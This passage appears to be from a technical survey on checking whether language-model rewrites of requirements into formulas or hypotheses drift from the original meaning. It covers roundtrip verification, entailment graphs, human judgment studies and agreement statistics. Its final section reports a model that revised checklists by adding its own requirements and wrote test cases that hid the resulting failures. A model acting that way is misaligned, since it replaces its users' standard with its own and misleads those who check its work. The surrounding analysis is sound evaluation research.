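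The proof applies only to the formulas, so its result depends heavily on their vocabulary. If one formula uses `opted_out` and the other uses `declined_warnings` for the same thing, the solver treats the terms as unrelated and reports a difference that doesn't exist. If the vocabulary has only one term for both a warning and a link to a warning, the solver misses the difference between them. This example also covers only one answer, so it can't detect a change from "every answer" to "at least one answer". Detecting that change requires formulas with quantifiers.

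The check can also include facts about the setting. If the app has no opt-out feature, the line `(assert (not opted_out))` makes the two formulas equivalent, and dropping the exception does no harm until someone adds the feature.

### Formalize, translate back, formalize again

A solver can't tell whether a formula matches the original sentence. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, look for evidence of this without needing a correct formula to compare against. Their method has four steps:

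1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translates that English text into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

They tested it on 227 rules from Texas statutes, 150 about traffic and 77 about wildlife, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at the first attempt, depending on the model and the subject. Repairing the failed step raised these shares.

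Amrollahi and colleagues tested whether passing was related to faithfulness by using a small NLI model to compare each original rule with its back-translation in both directions. They sorted the pairs into six categories, applying the conditions below from top to bottom. The last two columns combine the results of all their repair methods, so most rules count several times.

| Category | Condition | Rules that passed | Rules that failed |
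|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Either contradiction score is at least 0.6 | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| Equivalent | Both entailment scores are at least 0.7 and both contradiction scores below 0.2 | 42.4% | 38.4% |
| Strengthened | Original entails back-translation (at least 0.6), but not the reverse (below 0.4) | 21.7% | 15.5% |
| Weakened | Back-translation entails original (at least 0.6), but not the reverse (below 0.4) | 10.7% | 9.7% |
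| Related | Both entailment scores are at least 0.3 and both contradiction scores below 0.3 | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Unrelated | Anything else | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The labels "strengthened" and "weakened" appear to be swapped. The hypothesis that drops R1's exception entails R1 but doesn't follow from it, so it is stricter, yet these conditions would label it "weakened". Switching the two names before reusing the thresholds would fix this.

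Amrollahi and colleagues count only "contradiction" and "unrelated" as drift, because only those two were clearly more common among rules that failed the equivalence check. By this measure, after targeted repair, failing rules had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones. Failing rules drifted more often for both models and both subjects, and also before any repair. But some groups are small. The lowest ratio comes from 3 of 22 failing rules and 12 of 128 passing ones.

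This is an encouraging sign of general faithfulness, but it is weak evidence about changes in scope. A dropped exception would normally produce entailment in only one direction, which this measure doesn't count as drift. The NLI model is also known to be biased towards predicting entailment when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise. Deleting "to a user who has not opted out" from the faithful hypothesis leaves only words from the original, so the model could wrongly predict entailment in both directions and label the two equivalent.

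One of the researchers checked 25 formulas without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed to be faithful. The other four each had a minor fault. If passing were unrelated to faithfulness, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in five. The results show that a failed round trip doesn't necessarily mean the first formula is wrong, since the meaning can change in the second or third step.

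Exceptions were a recurring cause of failure. The model restated them as positive rules, and the next step then encoded the opposite meaning. With R1, "unless the user has opted out" could become "Users who have opted out receive no warning", which turns an exemption into a ban.

### How a round trip can agree on the wrong rule

A round trip can also succeed when both formulas contain the same mistake:

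| Step | Result for R1 |
|---|---|
| Original | The assistant must include a safety warning in every answer that gives a medication dose, unless the user has opted out. |
| First formula | dose → warning |
| Back-translation | Every answer that gives a medication dose includes a safety warning. |
| Second formula | dose → warning |
| Solver | Equivalent |

The model loses the exception in the first step and is not given the original again, so it cannot restore the exception. The solver compares the formulas only with each other. Across all repair methods, about 16% of results that passed the equivalence check still showed drift in the NLI comparison.

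Comparing the back-translation with the original can catch this if the comparison is reliable. Another option is to formalize the original several times and compare the results, as in the study of hemodialysis requirements. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes an Amazon service, Automated Reasoning checks, that does this when it validates statements against a written policy. Its soundness exceeded 99% in the developers' benchmarks, which tested the validation of statements, not the rewriting of requirements. As with ambiguities, though, repetition can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

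To check a hypothesis, it is better to formalize it and the requirement separately, preferably with different models or with a person writing one of the formulas. The solver then compares formulas for two texts the practitioner actually has, and each formula is short enough to check against the requirement record.

### Between sufficient and necessary conditions

These tests all check for equivalence, but Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, argue that verification often needs entailment in only one direction. A formula is sufficient if everything that satisfies it satisfies the intended requirement, so it is safe to enforce. A formula is necessary if everything that satisfies the requirement satisfies the formula, so it is safe to rely on. A sufficient hypothesis is therefore faithful or strengthened and gives no false passes, while a necessary one is faithful or weakened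 and gives no false failures.

Their method has a language model write several candidate formulas. A solver arranges them in an entailment graph, with an arrow from each formula to every strictly weaker one. (In older language-processing research, "entailment graph" means a graph of phrases linked by statistical predictions.) To find the weakest sufficient candidates, a search starts with strong candidates and moves to weaker ones as long as the additional situations they allow still satisfy the requirement. A language model has to judge whether they do, because the requirement is in ordinary language.

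For R1, with three candidates, the search would take these steps:

| Move | Additional answers allowed | Do they comply with R1? |
|---|---|---|
| From "every dose" to "every dose, unless the user has opted out" | A dose without a warning, for a user who has opted out | Yes: make the move |
| From there to "every prescription dose, unless the user has opted out" | A non-prescription dose without a warning, for a user who has not opted out | No: stop |

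The search stops at the faithful version. A reverse search starts with weak candidates and looks for the strongest one that the requirement entails.

When a requirement is ambiguous, the two searches can end at different formulas. For R1, the suppressing version, which bans warnings after an opt-out, is sufficient on either reading, and the exempting version is necessary on either reading. For a single answer, the two versions differ only when the user has opted out and the assistant gives a dose with a warning anyway. Acar and Goldweber call such a set of undecided situations the "ambiguity residue". This case prompts the question suggested earlier for R1's author.

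One of their examples is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) rule that all methods in part of a programming interface must have logging enabled. Of ten candidate formulas, four allowed a configuration with no methods, while three required at least one method and logging for every method. A majority vote would choose the looser version, but the rule was meant to be strict. The graph search chose the strict version and identified a configuration without methods as the ambiguous case. A transcript in which no answer gives a dose raises the same problem of vacuous satisfaction.

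Acar and Goldweber tested this on 20 AWS properties for which the candidates disagreed. According to an expert's review, the graph search never chose a formula that was too weak. It matched the reference formula 18 times and was stricter than necessary twice. Majority voting chose a formula that was too weak in five cases, and so did the same language model when it judged each candidate as a whole. The model also rejected every candidate in another six cases. This suggests that models judge a specific difference between two formulas more reliably than a whole formula, although 20 cases is a small sample.

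The accompanying proofs guarantee a safe result only if the language model never wrongly approves a move. Of the 23 approved moves that a solver could check, one was wrong. In a larger test with 152 statements, the researchers found three selections that were too weak, and they inspected only the cases that another model call had flagged. (They conclude that at least 149 were safe, but this should be "at most".)

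### Choosing a stronger or weaker hypothesis on purpose

A stronger hypothesis can be a good choice for a check that blocks or approves something. If the logs don't show who has opted out, a practitioner could test whether every answer that gives a dose includes a warning, since any transcript that passes also complies with R1. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with a dose, this test would fail 80 compliant answers. A reviewer could check these once someone has found the missing settings.

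A weaker hypothesis can be useful when every failure must be a real violation of R1. If the checker recognises prescription drugs reliably but often misses other medicines, the practitioner could test only prescription doses. An answer that fails this test violates R1, but one that passes may still give an over-the-counter dose without the required warning. A weaker hypothesis is also suitable when another team wants to use R1 as an assumption, because R1 entails it.

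Outputs can be tested against a stronger and a weaker hypothesis together when both are available. An output that passes the stronger one complies with the requirement, one that fails the weaker one violates it, and a reviewer checks the rest. An incomparable hypothesis can't replace either, because neither passing nor failing it settles whether the output complies. A stronger hypothesis that no output can satisfy never gives a false pass, but it is useless because it rejects everything.

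Neither version is suitable for measuring how often an assistant complies, because the size of the error depends on how many users opt out or ask about non-prescription drugs. Two assistants with different users could therefore get different scores even if they follow R1 equally well. If a practitioner chooses a one-sided hypothesis, its direction and the reason for it belong in the requirement record. Otherwise, someone who later sees "failed" next to R1 may conclude that the assistant broke the rule.

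## Validating rewrites against human judgments

A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but people have to decide what a requirement demands. Practitioners therefore need human judgments to estimate how often a model's rewrites drift and how far to trust an automatic checker. Researchers have asked people to judge paraphrases, simplified insurance clauses, revised user stories and formalized laws, but apparently not hypotheses made from requirements. Their results are still useful for choosing judges and questions.

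### Authors, experts and lay readers

A requirement's author knows best what it was for, but may approve a rewrite for the wrong reason. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 software students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new programming environment. GPT-4o revised them, and the participants compared each revision with their original. They preferred the revisions on all four measures, although the effect was smaller for alignment with their intent (0.76) than for readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity (about 0.85 each). They knew which version came from an AI, which may have influenced their ratings.

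For 43% of the revisions, participants reported that the model had added something important that they hadn't written. Such additions are welcome when people are still working out what they want, but in a compliance check they are drift. A hypothesis that requires every safety warning to list side effects is stricter than R1, even if R1's author likes the idea. It helps to ask authors separately whether a hypothesis matches what they wrote and whether it matches what they want. If it matches only what they want, they should change the requirement before anyone tests against it.

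Domain experts are more likely to notice mistakes. The ten experienced participants found factual or logical errors in six of their 50 revisions, while the 16 less experienced participants found them in only one of their 80. The two groups saw different revisions, so the experts' may have contained more errors, but it seems more likely that the less experienced participants overlooked some.

Technical vocabulary is another reason to ask experts. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette et al., 2025) explains that Quebec law uses "automobile" only for vehicles moved by mechanical force, while "vehicle" also covers those moved by people, such as bicycles. Most lay readers would accept one word for the other. Lay judgments are still useful when a requirement addresses the public, or when the checker is an NLI model trained on everyday judgments. If experts and lay readers understand a hypothesis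 differently, such a model's output may well match the lay reading.

### What overall ratings miss

Beauchemin and colleagues had five law students compare 297 clauses from Quebec insurance forms with simplified versions by GPT-4 Turbo. The students judged whether each version conveyed the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. They first classed it as accurate (7 to 10), seemingly imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1), then subtracted a point from the top score in that range for each omission, invented fact, inconsistent term or factual confusion.

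On this scale, the same dropped exception can score a 9 or a 5, depending on which bracket the rater chooses. Three of the students often gave a 10, while the other two were stricter and gave more 1s. The researchers averaged the scores, but an average can fall in a bracket that no student chose. For example, if three students give a clause 10 and two give it 1, the average is 6.4.

Usefulness ratings can hide serious changes in meaning. In *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs* (Roßkothen, Fuchß et al., 2026), five specialists at an automotive software company sorted rewritten requirements into four categories: acceptable as they stood, fixable within seconds, useful as a draft, or no help. A rewrite that drops a "not" reverses the requirement but takes only a second to fix, so it could land in the second-best category. That rating makes sense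 if someone will edit the rewrite, but not if they will run it as a test.

The specialists also rated rewrites by people, without knowing that people had written them. Of these 103 ratings, 32 were in the bottom two categories, even though students and researchers had written the rewrites in a reviewed process. So a human rewrite is not automatically a reliable standard for judging a model's.

Completeness ratings can be high even when important content is missing. In *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025), ten students assessed 60 software specifications that two language models had generated from food-safety rules, mostly Canadian regulations, with two students assessing each specification. Of the completeness ratings, 94% were "mostly complete" or "fully complete", but "mostly complete" allowed for minor omissions, and only 75% were "fully complete". Of the 105 written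 comments, 64 pointed out a problem. Thirteen comments concerned missing clauses, and eight concerned whole missing requirements.

One provision covers food made abroad. If the label names the responsible person in Canada, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, in English and French, unless the label shows where the food comes from. The generated specification required the name and address but left out those words, which are the point of the rule. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious kind of error, because software can pass its tests and still break the law. Another provision requires inspectors to calculate the quantity of a liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The specification blocked any measurement at another temperature, which is much stricter. Both reviewers objected in their comments, where they could explain the problem in a way that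 a rating doesn't allow.

### Metrics that track expert ratings

Automatic similarity scores correlate only moderately with expert ratings. Roßkothen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.451 for BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to compare a rewrite with a human-written one. A score for whether the two use the same sentence template reached 0.371. The best weighted combination of measures reached 0.503, but they chose the weights using the same ratings, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

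For requirements that people had split into three or more sentences, BERTScore's correlation fell to about 0.15, which was not statistically significant. These requirements probably have more conditions and exceptions that a rewrite could drop, so the metric seems least informative for the rewrites that practitioners most need to check.

On the insurance clauses, BERTScore had a similar correlation with the law students' average ratings (0.46), but it was higher than the human rating 82% of the time. Using the students' cut-off for BERTScore would therefore mean accepting many poor rewrites. The metric that Beauchemin and colleagues trained on the students' ratings had a correlation of 0.74. They also checked whether metrics gave identical sentences the maximum score and unrelated sentences zero. No existing metric passed both checks, and theirs did so only after training on such pairs. These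 pairs are also a simple way to identify inattentive human judges.

### Asking which text demands more

Comparing two texts on a named dimension is easier than scoring each one. The human study by Belem and colleagues is a good model. They recruited 138 English-speaking adults with university degrees, each of whom had to give the majority answer to at least four of five screening questions. Participants then compared 20 pairs of sentences, each an original scientific finding and a model's rewrite, labelled "Text A" and "Text B" in random order. They chose which was more confident on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. The researchers excluded nine people for reasons set in advance, such as failing a hidden attention check, which left 129 people and about 11 judgments for each of the 240 pairs. Participants received $4 for the task, which typically took 15 minutes.

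To compare a requirement with its rewrite, judges could answer the question "Which rule is harder to comply with?" The options should be A, B, neither, and "each is harder in some situations". The last option is needed because a single scale from weaker to stronger can't represent such pairs. The hypothesis should be worded as a rule so that judges can't identify the original by its grammatical form.

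Belem and colleagues' tests on models suggest why comparing texts works better than scoring them one at a time, which gives strong and very strong claims almost the same score. One scoring model, trained on human ratings of certainty, gave 0.997 to a sentence with "suggested" and 0.999 to a version with "strongly support".

The 129 participants agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Three of the researchers had earlier labelled 150 pairs with known changes. They agreed well on pairs with a planted shift in certainty (a kappa of about 0.74) but poorly on pairs that were meant to have none (0.22). People seem to recognise a clear shift but disagree about how small a difference counts as a shift.

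A judge asked "Do these mean the same?" has to decide how large a difference counts as a change in meaning. When He and colleagues replaced a duty to oppose torture with a ban on endorsing it, most of the seven people they asked saw no substantial change.

### Verdicts on concrete cases

People can also judge the requirement and the hypothesis separately. One group decides whether a conversation violates the requirement, and another decides whether the hypothesis is true of the same conversation. If the rewrite is faithful, the verdicts should match.

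Four short cases are enough to separate four drifted versions of R1. In each, the conversation has only one answer.

1. The user has opted out of warnings and asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take. The assistant replies that an adult can take one or two 200 mg tablets, and gives no warning.
2. The user has not opted out, asks the same question and gets the same reply.
3. The user has not opted out and asks for the usual adult dose of amoxicillin, a prescription antibiotic. The assistant gives the dose and a link to a page of safety warnings, but the answer itself contains no warning.
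4. The user has not opted out and asks when the next train to Leeds leaves. The assistant gives the time and no warning.

The drifted versions drop the exception for users who have opted out, cover only prescription medicines, accept a link in place of a warning, or drop the condition that the answer gives a dose.

| Case | R1 | Exception dropped | Prescription only | Warning or link | Dose condition dropped |
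|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | False: false failure | True | True | True |
| 2 | Violates | False | True: false pass | False | False |
| 3 | Violates | False | False | True: false pass | False |
| 4 | Complies | True | True | True | False: false failure |

Each version gives the wrong verdict on a different case, so the case it gets wrong shows what the rewrite changed. If people judging by R1 itself disagree on case 3, the problem is the vague term "safety warning", not the rewrite.

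Other kinds of drift need different test cases. To catch a change from "every answer" to "almost every answer", judges need a longer conversation in which only one of many answers lacks the warning. To distinguish the two readings of "unless", they need a case where a user has opted out but gets a warning anyway. To test whether "must" has become "should", they need a policy or a case with a good reason for leaving out the warning.

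A study could follow these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the rewrites in use. Keep rewrites with planted edits in a separate batch, because they can't show how common drift is.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen the rewrites write the cases from the requirement record. Each condition, exception and threshold needs a case on either side of it.
3. Give each judge either the requirement or the hypothesis, never both. A judge who has just read R1 may mentally restore an exception that the hypothesis lost.
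4. Ask "Does this conversation violate the rule?" or "Is this sentence true of the conversation?" Offer "the conversation doesn't settle it" as an answer, and ask for a one-sentence reason.
5. Try the questions on a small batch, discuss the results with the judges and discard those answers. Beauchemin and colleagues used 15 practice clauses for this.
6. Compare the two groups' verdicts case by case.

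The two questions in step 4 are of different kinds, and that alone can change the answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), people labelled the same objects differently when they answered a factual question than when they judged whether a rule was violated. A gap between the groups may therefore come from the kind of question rather than from drift.

To measure this effect, a third group can judge a hypothesis that experts have confirmed is faithful. Suppose 10% of the people who see R1 call case 1 a violation, 15% of those who see the faithful hypothesis call it false, and 90% of those who see the drifted hypothesis call that false. The change of question then accounts for about 5 of the 80 percentage points between the first and last groups, and the drift accounts for the other 75.

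With 150 rewrites, four cases each, two texts and five judges per text, a study needs 6,000 case verdicts, not counting the third group. A study would need fewer verdicts if two experts compared every sampled requirement directly with its hypothesis, and case verdicts were collected only for safety rules and for rewrites on which the experts disagreed.

### An ordered checklist for experts

Experts who compare texts directly can use a checklist. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) describe one for rules that language models extracted from an Australian telecommunications code. The models wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations and permissions and lets one rule override another. The evaluator answers six questions in order:

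1. Do the rules together cover every aspect of the text?
2. Is the rule syntactically valid and not redundant?
3. Does it have the right meaning?
4. Are the modality and any negation correct?
5. Are the preconditions appropriate?
6. Are the names of its terms meaningful, and reused where appropriate?

The first of the six questions applies to a whole passage, and the other five apply to each rule. Once a rule fails a question, it also counts as failing all the later ones. A passage's score is the average share of questions 2 to 6 that its rules pass, halved if the rules miss part of the text. For example, a rule that turns permission to close a complaint into an obligation passes only questions 2 and 3, so it scores 0.4. A rule with the wrong preconditions scores 0.6, although it could do just as much harm.

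Asking about completeness first keeps a model from scoring well by translating only the easy parts. However, we can't tell from the scores how common each kind of error is, because a rule with the wrong modality also counts as having the wrong preconditions, even if they are correct. To measure the error rate for each type of drift, experts should answer every question regardless of their earlier answers.

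In a separate comparison with an expert's formalization, the models gave every term the correct deontic label, but no model fully matched more than 69% of the expert's rules. Some mismatches were harmless, such as one rule divided into several. Even so, the result suggests that experts should spend more time on conditions than on modals, at least in texts that state their modals plainly.

### Why judges disagree

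Low agreement can come from careless mistakes, from a vague question or from a requirement with several admissible readings. Each needs a different response.

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Judges reject their own answers when they see them again | Correct the answers or add judges |
| Vague question | Some judges are stricter than others on nearly every item | Define the threshold and run another pilot |
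| Several readings | Judges stand by their answers, and their reasons show different interpretations of the same words | Record the readings and ask the author |

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate labelling mistakes from real differences of opinion. Four annotators labelled 500 premise-hypothesis pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, counting each label once per pair.

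Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only explanations that their writers still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, since removing unpopular labels also removes disagreement. But pairs still had an average of 1.28 labels after peer review, so not every disagreement came from a mistake.

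In one pair, the premise is that a price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that it can be as much as $5. An annotator first labeled the pair a contradiction but later rejected that reasoning, because a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the reasoning. A majority can therefore accept a misreading, and requirements with thresholds are easy to misread in this way.

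Forcing judges to choose one answer can hide that they consider several reasonable. Suppose 100 people judge case 3: 30 think only "violates" is defensible, 10 think only "complies" is, and 60 would accept either. If 80% of those 60 choose "violates" when they have to pick, "violates" gets 78 votes. If only 20% do, it gets 42, so the majority switches to "complies" even though nobody's view of the case has changed.

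Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting people select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The model that looked best under the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. Someone who chooses a drift checker using forced "same" or "different" labels could also end up with a worse one.

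Expertise doesn't remove disagreement either. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into logic. The coders agreed on only about 3% of the rules, even when rules with the same meaning counted as matches. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. The 3% figure therefore greatly overstated how much they differed about the law, but they still disagreed on many rules.

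### When to adjudicate and when to keep the distribution

Adjudication, or settling on one answer, is appropriate when a judge has made a mistake or when somebody has the authority to decide. In the 2024 study *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, eight people judged which of 51 kinds of personal information were appropriate to share in 14 kinds of forms. The researchers labelled an item necessary only if none of the eight disagreed, but where they had identified an applicable norm, they used it instead of the votes. Similarly, if an operator's policy defines "safety warning", that definition should override the judges' opinions.

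A majority vote is a poor way to detect drift, because four people who overlook a dropped exception can outvote the one who sees it. But rejecting a rewrite after any objection becomes too strict as judges are added, just as a checklist does as items are added. A better rule is to have an expert review any rewrite that a judge objects to.

When judges stand by different readings and nobody has the authority to choose between them, the practitioner should keep the distribution of answers. For example, more votes wouldn't settle whether a condition is necessary as well as sufficient, since the practitioners surveyed by Fischbach and colleagues were almost evenly divided on that question.

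The distribution of judgments also shows whether a rewrite preserves an ambiguity. Suppose 60% of judges think R1 allows a warning after an opt-out, and 40% think it forbids one. If judges split in about the same way on the hypothesis, the rewrite has preserved the ambiguity. If 95% of them read the hypothesis the same way, the rewriter has chosen one reading, and the practitioner should record that choice.

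### Agreement measures

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two judges: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two experts check 100 rewrites and disagree about six, with each of them finding drift in three that the other accepts. The result depends on how common drift is:

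| Both say "drift" | Both say "faithful" | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 6 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 0.88 |

If drift is rare, kappa can be low even when the experts are careful. Nor does 94% agreement prove that they are good at finding drift, because in the first row they agree on only two of the eight rewrites that either of them flagged. A report should include the four counts as well as kappa.

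Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two judges, missing answers and ordered scales. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. On a ten-point scale, the version for unordered categories counts 9 versus 10 as the same amount of disagreement as 1 versus 10, so the report should specify the version.

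The average of many judges' ratings can be reliable even if individual judges are not. If alpha approximates the reliability of one judge, the reliability of an average of k judges is roughly kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). This is roughly 0.8 for Belem and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.25 and about 11 judges per pair, and about 0.36 for the five law students, whose alpha was 0.10. The formula assumes that judges differ only through independent noise, so it doesn't apply if they interpret the text differently.

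Belem and colleagues validated their model judge by comparing its answers with the human average. The correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.34 between a typical participant and the average of the others. The model was thus a better substitute for the group than one randomly chosen person. Individual answers are so noisy that this is an easy test to pass, and it doesn't show that the model would catch a dropped exception that most people miss.

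A test for systematic differences between judges doesn't measure how much they agree. Hassani and colleagues found no statistically reliable differences within their pairs of reviewers, but their test checks whether one reviewer is consistently more generous than the other. Two reviewers who disagreed at random could easily pass it.

### Error rates and the rule of three

The results should show the rate for each type of drift separately, because a single overall rate can hide a serious weakness. They should also give the number of rewrites in which each type could have occurred, since a model can drop an exception, for example, only if the requirement has one. Each rate should have a confidence interval. If 6 of 150 rewrites have drifted, the estimate is 4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 8.5%.

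Finding no drift doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no drift in n independent rewrites is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the same 95% upper bound as for a judge's miss rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. If none of 150 sampled rewrites shows drift, the upper bound on the drift rate is 3/150, or 2%. In a collection of 10,000 rewrites, up to about 200 could still have drifted. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 sampled rewrites with no drift. If one of the 150 had drifted, the bound would rise to about 3.1%.

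The bound applies only to the types of rewrite in the sample. If 30 of the 150 requirements have an exception, finding no dropped exceptions gives a bound of about 10% for that error. Rewrites that share a template aren't independent, because one mistake in the template can affect them all. So 150 rewrites from ten templates provide much less evidence than 150 independent ones.

The rule also assumes that the judges notice every case of drift. Researchers can test this by planting drift in some of the rewrites. If the judges catch 80% of the planted cases, and real drift is about as easy to spot, the 2% bound becomes 2% / 0.8, or 2.5%.

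To learn more about a rare but risky group, a practitioner can sample it more heavily and then weight the results. Suppose 10% of all requirements have an exception, and the sample has 75 requirements with one and 75 without. If six rewrites of requirements with an exception have drifted and none of the others have, the raw rate is 4%. The estimated rate is 8% for requirements with an exception and 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.8%, for the whole collection.

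## Correcting rewrites and deciding which to accept

A practitioner who finds drift in a rewrite can correct it by hand or have a model redo it. Having a model redo it takes little effort, but the new version can introduce new drift, or pass the check without being more faithful to the requirement. Researchers have measured such corrections in scientific paraphrasing, rule extraction and translation into logic, but apparently not in hypotheses made from requirements.

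### Adding instructions to the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what to preserve. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings: to preserve the meaning of the text, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across models. For news rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

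The third instruction, which was about certainty, mainly changed the direction of the errors. Models had raised the certainty of paraphrases about 1.4 times as often as they lowered it, and the first two instructions left that ratio unchanged. The third brought the ratio down to about 1, but four in ten paraphrases still had the wrong certainty.

The original prompt may have made the problem worse by telling models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which encourages them to replace words such as "may". A prompt for rewriting requirements should instead tell the model to copy the quantifier, condition and exception word for word. This will probably work better than a general request for accuracy, which made three of the four models in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison overgeneralize more. However, it also needs testing.

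Instructions can also conflict with the purpose of the rewrite. When their model assesses a requirement's quality, Inthongsuk and colleagues tell it not to introduce numbers or conditions that the requirement lacks. But when a requirement is hard to verify, they have the model add an observable acceptance condition. That addition may improve a draft requirement, but it counts as drift when the requirement is being rewritten as a hypothesis.

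### Having a judge request repairs

Datla and colleagues tested a repair step in their system for extracting rules from policies. A judge model checked for missing hazards, an empty scope, evidence that nobody could verify, and conflicts between a rule and its exceptions. When it found a problem, another model call made a minimal edit. The table shows each field's similarity to the human-written version, from 0 to 1.

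| Field | GPT-5-mini | With repair | GPT-4o-mini | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.535 | 0.662 | 0.632 | 0.620 |
| Requirement | 0.539 | 0.563 | 0.395 | 0.269 |
| Conditions | 0.445 | 0.432 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| Exceptions | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.872 | 0.789 |
| Evidence | 0.516 | 0.590 | 0.301 | 0.336 |

For GPT-5-mini, repair most improved the actor and evidence fields, which were among the things the judge checked. The requirement field barely improved for GPT-5-mini and lost about a third of its similarity for GPT-4o-mini. Conditions became slightly worse with both models. Datla and colleagues write that repair improved the match on actors for both models, but their figures show a small decline for GPT-4o-mini.

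The scores have no confidence intervals, and harmless rewording can lower them, so the small differences mean little. The large drop for GPT-4o-mini is a better reason for caution. A weak model can damage a rule while repairing it, so every repaired rewrite has to go through the full check again. The judge also had no instruction to look for changed modals or quantifiers, so the repair step is unlikely to fix those errors.

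### Finding the faulty step first

When the two formulas in a round trip differ, the mistake could be in the first formula, the back-translation or the second formula. Amrollahi and colleagues had a model identify the first faulty step, repair only that step and redo the later ones. They allowed up to three repairs per rule and compared this method with repairing a random step and with starting over. The table shows the share of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent.

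| Translating model and subject | No repair | Random step | Starting over | Step diagnosed by the same model | Step diagnosed by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, traffic | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, wildlife | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | (same) |
| GPT-5.2, traffic | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.2, wildlife | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

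Diagnosis helped only when the model diagnosed well. GPT-5.2 blamed the first step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses, so it kept redoing the whole process. Much of this came from the prompt, which told the model to examine the steps in order and stop at the first failure. When told to consider all three steps together, GPT-5.2 blamed the first step in 9% of its first diagnoses on traffic rules, down from 84%, but this doesn't show that the new diagnoses were right. Even Claude's diagnoses matched a human's in only 7 of 11 cases, and in two repeat runs on the wildlife rules, using them no longer worked better than starting over.

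The rise in passing rules also overstates the improvement in faithfulness. Across the four rows of the table, with each model diagnosing its own errors, repair raised the number of passes from 258 to 378 out of 453. But the number of rules Amrollahi and colleagues counted as drifted in their NLI comparison fell only from 86 to 80. One reason is that Claude located the error in the last step in more than half of its diagnoses. Repairing that step changes only the second formula, so it can remove a false alarm but can't correct a mistranslated rule.

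To correct a hypothesis, the practitioner needs to know whether the mistake is in the requirement record, the hypothesis or the check. If R1's exception (the user has opted out) is missing from the record, the next rewrite from that record will lack it too, even if the practitioner corrects the current hypothesis.

### Repairs that satisfy only the models

A model that reviews its own work may replace the original standard with its own. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 revise hand-written checklists for security reports over four rounds, looking for ambiguities and gaps. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, mostly because the model added requirements that reports explain how to fix the problems.

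Having the model write its own tests didn't reveal the mistake. In another experiment, the model revised its own checklists using test reports it had also written. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, yet the checklists passed only 5.6% of the genuinely correct reports. The model had written the extra advice into its "correct" test reports. A single revision based on 36 reports with known correct verdicts raised the pass rate to over 80%. People should therefore write, or at least confirm, the cases used to test a repaired hypothesis.

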